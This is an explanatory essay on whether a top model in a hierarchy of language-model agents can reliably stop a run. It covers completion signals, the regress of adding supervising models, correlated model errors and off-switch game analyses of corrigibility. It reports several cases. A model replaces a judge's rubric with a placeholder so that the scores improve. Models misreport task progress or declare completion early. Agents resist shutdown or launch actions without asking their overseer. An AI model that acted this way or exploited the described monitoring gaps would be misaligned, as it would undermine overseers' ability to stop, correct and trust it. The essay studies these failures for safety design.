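# Can a language model at the top of an agent hierarchy hold real authority to stop it?

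## How a hierarchy of language models runs, and how it stops

An AI agent is a large language model joined to an ordinary computer program that lets it act. By itself, the model only turns text into more text. The program, called the runtime or the harness, sends text to the model, reads its output and carries out the actions specified there, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. Many agents now contain several models. One of them, the top model (also called the orchestrator, supervisor or chair), plans the work and delegates parts of it to other models, which may delegate in turn.

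Such a run spends money and can change files or send messages, so someone or something has to be able to stop it. In many current designs, the top model's output does that. But the top model is usually the same sort of system as the models below it and prone to the same mistakes, and putting another model above it seems only to move the problem up a level. The three main answers are to trust a well-disposed top model, to have plain code stop the run at a limit on calls or spending, and to put a switch outside the agent. Choosing among them takes some knowledge of what happens inside a run and of what exactly has stopped when people say an agent has stopped.

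### The loop

The runtime combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools into one text and sends it to the model. In OpenAI's coding agent, the model returns either a final response or a request for a tool call (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). If the model requests a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until an output contains no tool request. The runtime then sends that output to the user and ends the loop, even if the output is a question rather than an answer.

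Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user wants the failing tests in one file fixed. The model's first output is a request to run the tests; the runtime runs them and returns three failures. The second is a request to read the file and its tests. The third is a request to make an edit and then rerun the tests, and all three pass. The fourth is a sentence saying that the bug is fixed, with no tool request, so the runtime makes no further call.

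The tests did pass here, but the runtime checked only for a tool request. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot command-line agent, calls the program "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. It adds that the event log shows every model call, with no hidden calls for planning, evaluation or checking whether the work is complete.

### From a loop to a tree

One of the tools on the list can start another model. Anthropic's guide to sub-agents describes how this works in Claude Code, its coding agent. The first model outputs a request for the tool, including a written brief. The runtime then opens a second loop with its own history and tools. The new model, the sub-agent, normally sees the brief and some project files but not the conversation that led to it. When its loop ends, the first model receives only the sub-agent's final report, much as it would receive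 the contents of a file. Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, up to three layers down by default in Claude Code and five in OpenClaw, another agent runtime. Linking every model call to the call that caused it produces a call tree with the top model at the root.

In an invented example, a user wants a one-page note comparing how Norway and Portugal tax electric cars. The top model's first output requests two sub-agents, one to research each country, and the runtime starts a loop for each. The Norway researcher takes three calls, one each to search, open a page and write its report. The Portugal researcher takes four because the first page it opens is out of date. The runtime adds both reports to the top model's history and calls it a second time. This output contains a draft and a request for a third sub-agent to check each figure against its source. (This is a common practice. Anthropic's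 *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests using an independent sub-agent to verify code before anyone finalises it.) The checker opens the pages on its first call and reports one wrong tax rate on its second. The top model's third output contains the corrected note and no tool request, and the runtime delivers the note to the user.

The run took twelve model calls in four loops, and each loop ended when its model produced an output without a tool request. The checker found an error but could not keep the run open. Its report was text in the top model's history, and the top model could have ignored it and finished anyway. Claude Code puts a header on a sub-agent's report stating that any instructions or approvals inside it carry no authority from the user.

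The example simplifies the timing of real runs. In Claude Code, sub-agents start in the background by default. According to Anthropic's SDK documentation, unless the top model needs the sub-agent's report for its next action, the tool request returns at once with a notice that the sub-agent has started, and the report arrives in a later turn. The top model can therefore produce text while the sub-agents are still working. A background sub-agent can also leave a shell command running after its own turn ends. So work started during the run can continue after the top model's loop has ended.

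### Completion, limit and interruption

People use "the agent stopped" for three different events. Completion is a declaration that the work is done. A run reaches a limit when it uses up its allotted turns, money or time. An interruption is a halt from outside the run, usually by a person pressing a key.

In Anthropic's SDK, every run ends with a result message whose type shows whether the run succeeded, reached a turn limit, reached a budget limit or hit an error. Only the success type includes a final answer. If the user in the test-fixing case had allowed two turns, the run would have ended before the edit, with the tests still failing and nothing in the result to suggest they had been fixed. A step count alone doesn't show whether a run succeeded. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that an agent that gives up at the first error and an agent that exhausts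 its budget have both failed, one by stopping too early and the other too late.

GitHub also distinguishes between the loop ending and the task being complete. Copilot's runtime always emits one signal when the loop ends, which means only that processing has stopped. It emits a separate signal if the model calls a tool to mark the task complete, which the model may never do in ordinary chat. In autopilot, GitHub's unattended mode, if the loop ends without that tool call, the runtime adds a message in the position of a user's message, telling the model that it has not yet marked the task complete, and the loop starts again.

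Interruption is the hardest of these events to handle correctly, because it can arrive at any point. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), once the runtime accepts a stop, no tool should start, no new model request should go out, open requests for the user's approval should lapse, and the helpers should stop too. The paper also describes stops that were mistaken for other events. A stop that closed an approval request reached the model as "denied, do not retry", although nobody had refused anything. A stop that arrived while the runtime was waiting to retry counted as a failure.

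### Where the signal comes from

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) examined where the signal to continue or stop comes from in normal use in 17 widely used agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build runtimes. They read the frameworks' documentation and source code in August and early September 2026. The signal comes from the model's output in 13 frameworks and from the runtime's own state in 3. They left the last, CrewAI, unclassified because its documentation gives an iteration cap but no criterion for normal completion.

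The signals themselves take several forms.

| Signal | What the runtime looks for | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| A word in the text | A fixed phrase in the model's message | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| No tool request | Whether the output requests any tool | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangChain, LangGraph's ready-made agent, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
| A "finish" tool | A call to a tool that exists to end the work | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT |
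| Typed state | An event or condition in the program's own data | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify |
| A counter | A number of rounds running out | Semantic Kernel (5 by default) |

The other two of the 13, MetaGPT and Mastra, also rely on the model's output, but their documentation does not say in what form. Wang and colleagues class the absence of a tool request with the spoken phrase, even though ordinary code checks for it, because the code is still checking something the model generated. When a missing tool request ends the run, any plain-text reply stops it, whatever the reply says. Wang and colleagues found an example in the source code of OpenHands, a coding agent outside the 17. A reply with text and no tool request sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task, although it has a separate status for being stuck.

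The survey by Wang and colleagues shows that well-known frameworks routinely leave normal completion to the model. This matters all the more because the same paper found that models often misreport how far a task has got. Wang and colleagues picked the 17 frameworks to cover the field, not at random, so the count of 13 is not an estimate for agent software in general, and defaults change. Several of the 13 also have a counter that ends the run if the model doesn't, like the Vercel kit's default of 20 steps.

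Without a backstop, the loop can fail to end. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called Bisheng, where a loop continues for as long as the model's output contains tool calls. Each round adds the latest search request to the history and sends the longer history back to the model, with no cap or timeout on the loop. The loop may well end, but nothing guarantees it, because the model's output controls the exit, and the paper does not count such an exit as a deterministic bound. A scan of 6,549 agent repositories flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, which is under 1% of the repositories. The true share could be higher, because the scan leaves out runs that loop for reasons not visible in the source code.

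### Deciding and enforcing

Stop authority is the standing power to end a run. It has two parts, deciding that the run should end and making it end. In the electric-car example, the top model decided that the run should end, and the runtime enforced the decision by not calling that model again.

The decision to stop can be wrong even when enforcement works, and enforcement can fail even when the decision is right. Wang and colleagues show a run on a telecoms benchmark in which the model had to repair a customer's slow connection. The task required at least 200 megabits per second, but the model called the "done" tool when the speed was 27.5, and the runtime enforced that wrong decision by stopping. Suppose instead that the top model sends the Portugal researcher a message telling it to stop, and the researcher's next output requests another search. The message is a stop request, which takes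 effect only if a model responds as intended, whereas a hard stop takes effect whatever any model in the run outputs.

Some designs deliberately assign the two parts to different components. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) notes that the usual signals of completion are easy to produce. A model can output the word "done", its checklist can read "approved", and a second model acting as critic can find the answer plausible. The paper proposes that the agent may only submit a certificate of completion. A deterministic program checks the certificate against a trusted description of the task and a record of evidence that cannot be changed afterwards, and any failed check sends the agent back to work. This guards against stopping too early, as GitHub's autopilot message does, but it doesn't help when a model never submits a certificate. That case needs something like the fail-safe in *Semantic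 Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026). The loop checks its stop signals in a fixed order, starting with those that take the least computation. The last step is the fail-safe, which no setting turns off, and the proof that the loop terminates depends on it.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) lists four guarantees that a framework makes when it offers a stop. No sensitive action happens while a run is paused for approval; a rejected action never happens; an action happens at most once when a run resumes; and once the caller has observed a stop from a cancellation or timeout, the run has no further effects. The last guarantee covers effects in the world, so a framework does not meet it if the loop has ended but its last command is still deleting files.

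### Four tests

For stop authority to be real, and not a matter of good fortune or good manners, the stop should pass four tests.

1. It works whatever the models output.
2. It reaches everything the run started.
3. Those it governs cannot change it.
4. It acts within a known time.

The first rules out every stop request, including the fixed phrase, the missing tool request and the "finish" tool, as a way to halt a run that a model is wrongly continuing. The second matters because stopping one model in the tree may not stop the models below it. If the user in the example presses stop during the research, the top model's loop may end at once while two researchers keep searching.

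The third depends partly on who gave the order. In Claude Code, a sub-agent that the top model has stopped starts again if the top model sends it a message. If the user stopped the sub-agent in the same way, the runtime refuses the message and returns a notice that the agent was cancelled.

The fourth test is easy to overlook. Claude Code checks spending against a budget only after a response arrives, so a run can overshoot by the cost of that response plus whatever its remaining sub-agents spend before they stop. That is a fair limit on spending, but it doesn't set a time by which the run will end. The cancellation clause in *Stop Means Stop* has a similar gap, because it applies only once the caller observes the stop and doesn't specify how long that can take.

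A mechanism can be a hard stop for one part of the tree but not for the whole tree. Claude Code gives the top model a tool for stopping a sub-agent, such as the Portugal researcher. The runtime carries out the order, so nothing the researcher outputs can prevent it. For the run as a whole, the stop is only as dependable as the top model, which has to request it in its output. There is no model above the top model that could stop it in the same way.

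## The regress argument: why another supervising model may not help

The obvious remedy for a top model with nothing above it is to put another model there. Suppose the electric-car run gets a supervisor, a further language model that looks at the run every few turns and can order the runtime to end it. The supervisor may also misjudge when to stop, and then it needs a supervisor for the same reason the top model did. The argument has three premises:

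1. Any language model in charge of a run may fail to end it when it should end.
2. Anything that may fail in this way needs a supervisor with the power to end the run.
3. The supervisor is a language model.

Together they give every supervisor a further supervisor, and the chain never arrives at one that can do without.

People who build agents have run into this regress in practice. *The Infinite Regression of Meta-Agents* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes an operator who adds a reviewer to catch the worker's mistakes, then an auditor for the reviewer and a meta-auditor for the auditor, and ends up with "an infinite regression of bureaucracy". *Trust, Accountability and AI Coding Swarms*, a post about security checks on generated code, puts it bluntly: "Adding more AI to check AI is infinite regress." Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues from theory that only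 a sharper evaluator could certify an evaluator's limits, and that the sharper one has limits too, so the regress "has no privileged end point". Mahran counts people as evaluators along with language models, so putting a person at the top doesn't end the regress either.

### Three ways the chain can go

A chain of supervisors can continue forever, circle back on itself, or end in something that is not a language model. These options resemble Agrippa's trilemma in the theory of knowledge, in which a chain of reasons continues forever, circles back on itself, or ends in something taken for granted.

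Nobody can build an endless chain of supervisors, because each one takes at least one model call, and if every verdict had to wait for approval from the level above, no verdict would ever take effect. Any real chain ends at some level, and the last model in it has no supervisor. That may be acceptable, but anyone who accepts it has dropped the second premise and is trusting the model at the top. They need a reason to trust that model and not the one below it.

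If two models can each stop the other, every model has a supervisor and the number of models stays finite. This catches mistakes that only one of them makes, but it fails when the same thing misleads both. It also lets a faulty model stop a sound one, so someone has to write a rule into the runtime that decides whose order counts.

Loops between two models don't always end by themselves, either. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a production system that rewrites prompts automatically. One model drafts a change, and another, the Teacher, approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the first model drafts again with the Teacher's objections still in its history. Wahi worries that a draft accepted on the third attempt may only be better at getting this particular Teacher's approval. The exchange ends after at most three attempts, a limit that neither model controls.

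The remaining possibility is to drop the third premise and end the chain in a program, a switch or a person. Such an end point can fail too. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) calls the regress "trust recursion" and says that the end point's errors must not be correlated with those of the system it checks. By that standard, another language model is "external but not independent", but a physical measurement or the result of running a program qualifies. *Trust, Accountability and AI Coding Swarms* lists similar anchors for code, among them static analysers (programs that inspect code without running it) and databases of known vulnerabilities.

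But Yin's own experiment shows that using a different kind of checker is not enough. In a system for solving mathematics problems, a language model split each problem into parts, and a symbolic algebra program checked the solutions. The checker had passed all 42 of its unit tests. On 20 problems, the full system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the model alone got all 20 right every time. Yin attributes the losses mainly to the splitting, because the model sometimes gave the sound checker the wrong subproblem to check.

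Wahi reports a case in which a model was asked to improve the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The model proposed replacing the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then gave no ratings, so the program filled in a 3 everywhere. The 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program, ordinary code that worked as written throughout, then promoted the empty rubric.

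### Deciding and enforcing are separate regresses

Stop authority has two parts, deciding and enforcing, and "fail to end the run" can mean a failure in either. The regress argument conflates the two, although they behave quite differently.

An ordinary program can enforce a stop on the top model, because a language model runs only when a program calls it. This is as true of the top model as of the Portugal researcher. Once the runtime stops calling the top model, the model produces no further output, whatever its last output contained. The runtime only has to withhold the next call. It doesn't have to determine whether an arbitrary program will halt, which no general method can do.

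If the runtime is faulty, the operating system can kill it, and a person can cut the power to the machine. This chain of controls is short, and neither of those two steps depends on the text that the models produce. The chain works only if somebody wrote the runtime to withhold calls and no other program is issuing calls for the same job, and neither is guaranteed.

The runtime can carry out a stop at any moment, but something has to decide when to stop. A program can easily check whether a run has made 200 calls, but that count doesn't show whether the run is still worth continuing. If the Portugal researcher is opening its fifteenth page, it may be stuck, or it may be close to finding the one page with the current rate. To tell which, something has to read what the researcher has found and judge it. A program that only counts avoids the deciding regress because it doesn't make that judgment.

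Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that a monitor that works by inference relies on the same capacity it is meant to monitor, so it needs a monitor of its own, and that only a direct interrupt from outside the inference can end this regress. The interrupt must fire because a boundary has been crossed, not because stopping has the higher expected reward, and it must halt the process rather than adjust it. A runtime can halt the process, but triggering the halt at the right time is harder. Sarma's boundaries are norms, such as not asserting something without enough evidence, and Sarma also argues that no finite list of rules can capture a norm. A program that follows a list of rules could therefore be able to halt the run but fail to detect when it should.

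Wahi ran into the same difficulty but kept a language model, the Teacher, as judge, because no mechanical rule can tell whether a new instruction states a general principle or merely encodes the test cases. The Teacher has all the faults that Wahi criticises in such judges, but Wahi limited its power. The system applies a draft only if the mechanical checks and the Teacher both accept it, so the Teacher can never override a mechanical rejection. The system then keeps the change only if the measured score does not fall.

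In roughly 50 iterations, the system logged 13 automatic rejections and reversals. In six of these, the Teacher had approved a change that made the results worse, in one case taking a test suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the suite caught these mistakes. The numbers are small and come from one developer's system, with every model from the same family, but they show a judge making mistakes with limited consequences.

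The same rule would work for stopping. A run would continue only while both the counter and the supervising model allowed it. A mistaken supervisor could then end the run too early or let it go on to the limit, but not past it. The counter would therefore limit the harm from a bad judgement without making the supervisor's judgement reliable.

The regress applies only to models with authority, and a model can sit above the controlling program without having any. Bernstein's documentation page *Opt-in LLM watcher* describes such a model in software that coordinates coding agents. The watcher reads the events that a deterministic program emits and writes suggestions for the person on call, for example that a task has started four times with the same failure. If the watcher misses something, the run is no less controlled than it would be without one, so the watcher needs no supervisor of its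 own.

### How much risk further supervisors remove

The usual reply to the regress argument is that no supervisor has to be perfect. Each additional one lowers the chance that they all miss a problem, and that chance only has to be acceptably low.

The case for adding supervisors is sound if their misses are independent. Suppose a run ought to stop, each supervisor misses this with probability *p* = 0.1, and any one of them can order the stop. The run then continues only if all *k* supervisors miss, which has probability *p^k*. Now suppose that a shared weakness defeats all of them in a fraction *s* = 0.02 of cases. For example, a web page might contain text that convinces every model reading it that one more search is needed. The chance that all of them miss is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*p^k*.

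| Supervisors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 2% shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

A second supervisor is well worth adding. A third lowers the joint miss rate by less than one percentage point and a fourth by about a tenth of one, and no number of further levels brings it below 2%. Even if each supervisor's total miss rate is held at 10%, including the shared 2%, three of them still miss together 2.05% of the time. Halving the shared weakness helps slightly more than adding any number of supervisors after the second. With *s* at 1%, two supervisors miss together 1.99% of the time.

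The reassuring figures assume that supervisors work side by side and that any one of them can stop the run by itself, which is not how people usually draw a chain of command. If all three must agree to a stop, one miss keeps the run going, and even independent supervisors fail 27% of the time. In a strict hierarchy, where the top model can overrule the levels below, the run continues whenever the top model wrongly decides that it should. That happens 10% of the time however many levels there are, unless the reports from below improve the top model's judgement.

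Using several supervisors side by side also means more good runs are stopped by mistake. If each of three supervisors independently orders a stop in 5% of the runs that should continue, together they cut short about 14% of those runs.

### How similar the errors of language models are

The 2% in the table is invented, and no one seems to have measured the true figure for decisions to stop, but shared mistakes between language models have been measured on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. The average was 60% for 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% for 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where it would give about 13%.

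Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting to anyone than the others. But Kim and colleagues also found that agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and that it rose with accuracy even after controlling for company and architecture. This weakens the case for supervising a good model with another good model from a different company. The data predate the models of 2026, but nothing in the trend suggests that better models will agree less.

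Some of the models also judged the others' answers. A judge that made the same mistake as the model it was marking counted the mistake as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, and underrated models that were more accurate. A supervisor weaker than the model it supervises would likewise be liable to find fault with things that model got right.

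A simulation of hiring in the same paper comes closest to the floor in the table. Each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, and by that point adding firms did little to lower that share. Every firm was filling the same job, and some of those applicants were probably a poor match for it, so not all of the 20% is shared error.

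A decision to stop has only two options, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The more useful measure is therefore how often they are wrong about the same run. The forecasting study *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. Correlations among human forecasters usually range from 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research on different questions. Some correlation is also expected, because a surprising event will make any sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

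If two supervisors each miss with probability *p* and their misses have correlation *r*, both miss with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.1, that is 1% with no correlation and 2.8% with a correlation of 0.2, which is within the human range. With a correlation of 0.77, the second supervisor would reduce the miss rate only from 10% to 7.9%. The correlation between forecasting errors may not carry over to stop decisions, and may well be lower there. But the 1% figure, which assumes independent misses, looks hard to defend for two models given the same text.

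### What the added supervisor can see

Supervisors fail together partly because their training is similar and partly because they often read the same report. According to the blog post on meta-agents, a reviewer sees the worker's account of the problem and not the problem itself. Mason and Anand (2026) prove a similar point in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. If each judge in a stack receives only what the judge below passed on, two cases that look identical to the first judge must look identical to all the later ones.

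Suppose the Portugal researcher finds the current tax rate in one run and makes up a plausible rate in another, but writes the same report both times. A judge that has only the report cannot tell the runs apart, and neither can any number of cleverer judges above it if they have only the report too.

Mason and Anand themselves state that the proof does not apply to a judge that goes back to the original material or receives something extra, such as a record of which pages the researcher opened. The checker in the electric-car example opened the sources, so the proof does not apply to it. The proof does apply to a top model in Claude Code that relies on its sub-agents' final reports.

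Asking the lower model how sure it is may make supervision worse. Mason and Anand tested four small open models on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means confidence perfectly separates true answers from fabricated ones. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so they tended to be more confident when they were making things up. A measure of how widely the model had spread its probabilities over possible next words scored 0.757. Larger models may behave better, but in this case measuring the model's probabilities helped more than having another model read the same text.

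Mahran's theory gives a general test for whether an added monitor can help. It treats each monitor as sorting cases into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. A new monitor improves the monitors' combined ability to distinguish cases exactly when it separates at least one pair that every existing monitor groups together. A few lines of code that count repeated searches could therefore add more to three models reading reports than a fourth, stronger model reading the same reports. Telling two cases apart is necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor must also respond correctly to the difference.

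### Control decisions as samples

Some critics would take control away from the model altogether. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that letting a language model decide what runs next and when to finish is a category error. Loops, branches and sequences have to run exactly as specified. Programming languages guarantee this, but a model samples its output from a probability distribution, including the output that determines whether the loop continues.

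Their example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A three-line loop in ordinary code visits all eight. A model in charge of the loop may fetch the first page twice, leave out the fifth or stop early. Better models make such errors less often, but the chance of a fully correct run still shrinks as the job gets longer. A model with a 1% chance of wrongly ending a job on each turn will end about 63% of hundred-turn jobs too soon.

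Qi and colleagues also consider the common design in which one model writes a plan and the system executes it faithfully. They reply that the plan is itself sampled from a model, so the designer has only moved control "one level up". This is the regress argument applied to planners instead of supervisors. They propose ending the regress with code that controls the loop and calls the model only where a step needs reasoning.

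Sampling seems to be a lesser problem than the fact that nobody can state in advance for which inputs the model will decide correctly. An operator can set a model always to choose its most probable next word, which in principle makes the output repeatable, but the model may then end the job too early every time. The two kinds of mistake also compound differently. A model that ends a run too early gets no later turn to correct the mistake, while a model that wrongly continues gets another chance to stop on the next turn. If its misses were independent from turn to turn, a 10% miss rate would rarely delay the stop by more than a turn or two. But a model that has misunderstood the task is likely to misunderstand it on the next turn as well, so repeated chances to stop have the same weakness as stacked supervisors.

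As evidence, Qi and colleagues report results for an agent that operates a computer desktop, tested on three parts of the OSWorld benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside a program that controlled the loop, the agent completed 86.8% of tasks in at most 15 steps. The same model had scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps, but that figure comes from a public leaderboard, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loop from other differences between the two agents. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether an agent stops in time, only whether it completes tasks.

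Bernstein's *ADR-006* (2026), a design decision record for the agent-coordinating software with the watcher, gives a practical case against model managers. In an earlier project, a language model was supposed to keep the other agents supplied with work, but it "fell asleep regularly" and all the agents below it ran out of tasks. The developers moved scheduling into plain code, which uses no tokens and which they can test. They acknowledge that the scheduler cannot tell when a task description is ambiguous or change the plan when a task reveals that the plan was wrong, so they still need a model for those decisions.

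A defender of model orchestration can point out that people use agents largely for jobs whose steps they can't write down beforehand. When the Portugal researcher found that its first page was out of date, it looked for another, a step nobody had programmed. Qi and colleagues concede the point for exploratory work such as open-ended research, and claim only that a workflow with a known structure belongs in a program. Their design also leaves a good deal to the model. The program may prompt the model to choose the next stage and then branch on its answer, while the program keeps control of the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks. This ensures that the limits are enforced and narrows the model's choices, but the model still makes some of them.

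Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, would have the models exercise their judgment earlier, by designing deterministic procedures that then do the controlling. People would decide whether to deploy these procedures, which gives them time to inspect the model's work before anything depends on it. No supervisor has that time in the middle of a run. The approach suits a power grid better than a research job, where the right moment to stop depends on results that emerge during the run. For such jobs the defender still has a case, because some model or person has to judge during the run whether it is worth continuing, and it makes sense to want the top model to be good at that.

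## The first view: a well-disposed top model can hold the authority

The first argument for leaving the stop with the top model is that deciding when to stop takes judgment. In the electric-car run, the note may be finished, more searching may be futile because Portugal's current tax rate isn't online, or a web page may contain text that gets a researcher to send the user's files to a stranger. A program that only counts calls can't detect any of this. If any model can judge the run as a whole, it is the top model, because its history contains both the user's request and every sub-agent's report.

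Judgement alone doesn't answer the regress argument, because the top model can judge wrongly. The first view therefore also requires deference. A deferential top model asks when in doubt, ends the run when a person tells it to, and passes the order down to its sub-agents. The last supervisor in the chain is then a person. People make mistakes too, which Mahran's version of the regress allows for, but the money and files belong to the user, who is entitled to make mistakes with them.

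A stop of this kind is still a stop request, so its effectiveness depends on how reliably the top model defers. Researchers call this disposition to defer corrigibility, and much of the theory is mathematical analysis of when an agent with certain beliefs and preferences would let a person switch it off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, points out that the arguments only require the agent to act as if it had beliefs and preferences.

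### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent built to serve a person would leave its own off switch alone. In their game, the agent is considering an action and has three moves. It can act without asking, which includes disabling the switch. It can propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the agent off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero. The agent's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly how good or bad the action would be.

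Suppose the top model is considering another round of research. It estimates an 80% chance that the round would be worth $10 to the user and a 20% chance that it would cost the user $20, perhaps because the note would miss a deadline. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = $4 on average. Asking the user is worth 0.8 × 10 = $8 on average if the user knows the deadline and always chooses correctly, because only the good rounds go ahead.

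If a person always chooses correctly, asking them is never worse for the agent than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. An agent certain that the round was worth $10 would gain nothing by asking, and would lose if there were any chance that the person would wrongly refuse.

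Real users make mistakes. If the user chooses wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 8 − 12*e* dollars, so asking is better than acting only when *e* is below one third. If the user answers at random, asking is worth only $2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

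A designer could try to make the agent defer more by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the agent less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. Too little uncertainty is also a problem, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct.

The game also assumes that the person's answer is the agent's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The agent may also know things that the person doesn't, which the game leaves out. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. A top model has the whole history of a run, while the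 user may have read only a summary. If the model expects that the user may stop work that is about to succeed, it has a reason not to ask.

The game models incentives, so tests are needed to show whether current models behave as it predicts. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, turns an agent's trajectory, the record of its steps, into a shutdown evaluation.

### How confident an agent can be and still defer

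Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point at which an agent stops deferring, for one common way of describing its beliefs. The agent's belief about the value of its action is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The person tends to choose correctly but makes more mistakes when little is at stake, and *β* measures how error-prone the person is. At *β* = 1, the person approves an action worth 3 about 95% of the time, an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and a harmful action worth −1 about 27% of the time. The agent defers exactly when

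|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*.

With *σ* = 2 and *β* = 1, the limit is 2. An agent that expects the action to be worth 1.5 asks first. An agent that expects 2.5 acts without asking, even though it believes there is an 11% chance that the action is harmful. An agent that expects −2.5 switches itself off without asking.

For a positive *μ*, the advantage of asking over acting is minus the average of *x*/(e^(*x*/*β*) + 1), taken over the agent's belief about the value *x*. The fraction being averaged equals e^(−*x*/2*β*) multiplied by *x*/(e^(*x*/2*β*) + e^(−*x*/2*β*)), and the proof uses the fact that this second factor has opposite values at *x* and −*x*. Multiplying the agent's bell-curve belief by e^(−*x*/2*β*) gives another bell curve, up to scale, with its centre *σ*²/2*β* lower. If the new centre is at zero, the positive and negative halves cancel and asking is worth the same as acting, and if it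 is below zero, asking is better.

This formula is a problem for the first view, which relies on a top model that both has good judgement and defers. Good judgement about what the user wants means a small *σ*, and the limit shrinks with the square of *σ*. If *σ* falls from 2 to 1, the limit falls from 2 to 0.5, and an agent that used to ask at 1.5 now acts. This does little harm if the agent's confidence is justified, because it is usually right, but an overconfident agent stops asking in the cases where an answer would have helped most. Mason and Anand measured misplaced confidence in small models, which is a bad sign for a system whose deference depends on its uncertainty.

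The *β* in the formula is also the agent's estimate of the person's judgement, so an agent that underrates that judgement will defer too little.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

Agrawal and colleagues then put two such agents under one person. Each agent has its own action and the same three moves, and the two choose at the same time without communicating. Everyone receives the same actual payoff, but the agents can hold different beliefs about what it will be. A composition function *f* computes the combined value of both actions from their individual values, *u*₁ and *u*₂. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether two agents that would each defer if the other were switched off still defer when both are running.

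They do if the values add up, so that *f* = *u*₁ + *u*₂. Whatever the second agent does then adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options and cancels out of the comparison. This holds for any number of agents and any shape of belief, but only if the values add exactly. For example, an agent with *σ* = *β* = 1 defers up to an expected value of *μ* = 0.5, so it defers when its action is worth 0.4. If doing both actions brings a bonus of 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 once the other agent has acted, and it no longer defers.

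The paper's main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns and a marketing manager who can stop either. Agent 1 controls campaign 1 and agent 2 controls campaign 2. Each agent can launch its campaign regardless of the manager, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign for good. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60, so *f* = 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and *β* is 1. The table gives the expected payoff of agent 1 and then of agent 2, each calculated from that agent's own beliefs.

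| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 does best by asking, which gives it 0.49, while its other options give 0.48 and 0. The same is true for agent 2 if agent 1 scraps its campaign, so each agent is corrigible on its own.

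If both agents ask, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead. Agent 2 then gets 0.10 by launching and only 0.03 by asking, so it launches too. Agent 1 has no reason to switch back, because asking would now give it −0.18 instead of −0.10. Both launching is the only pure Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing its own move. Both agents expect to do worse there than if they both asked.

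If the agent asks before launching, the manager can choose to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Launching first removes that option.

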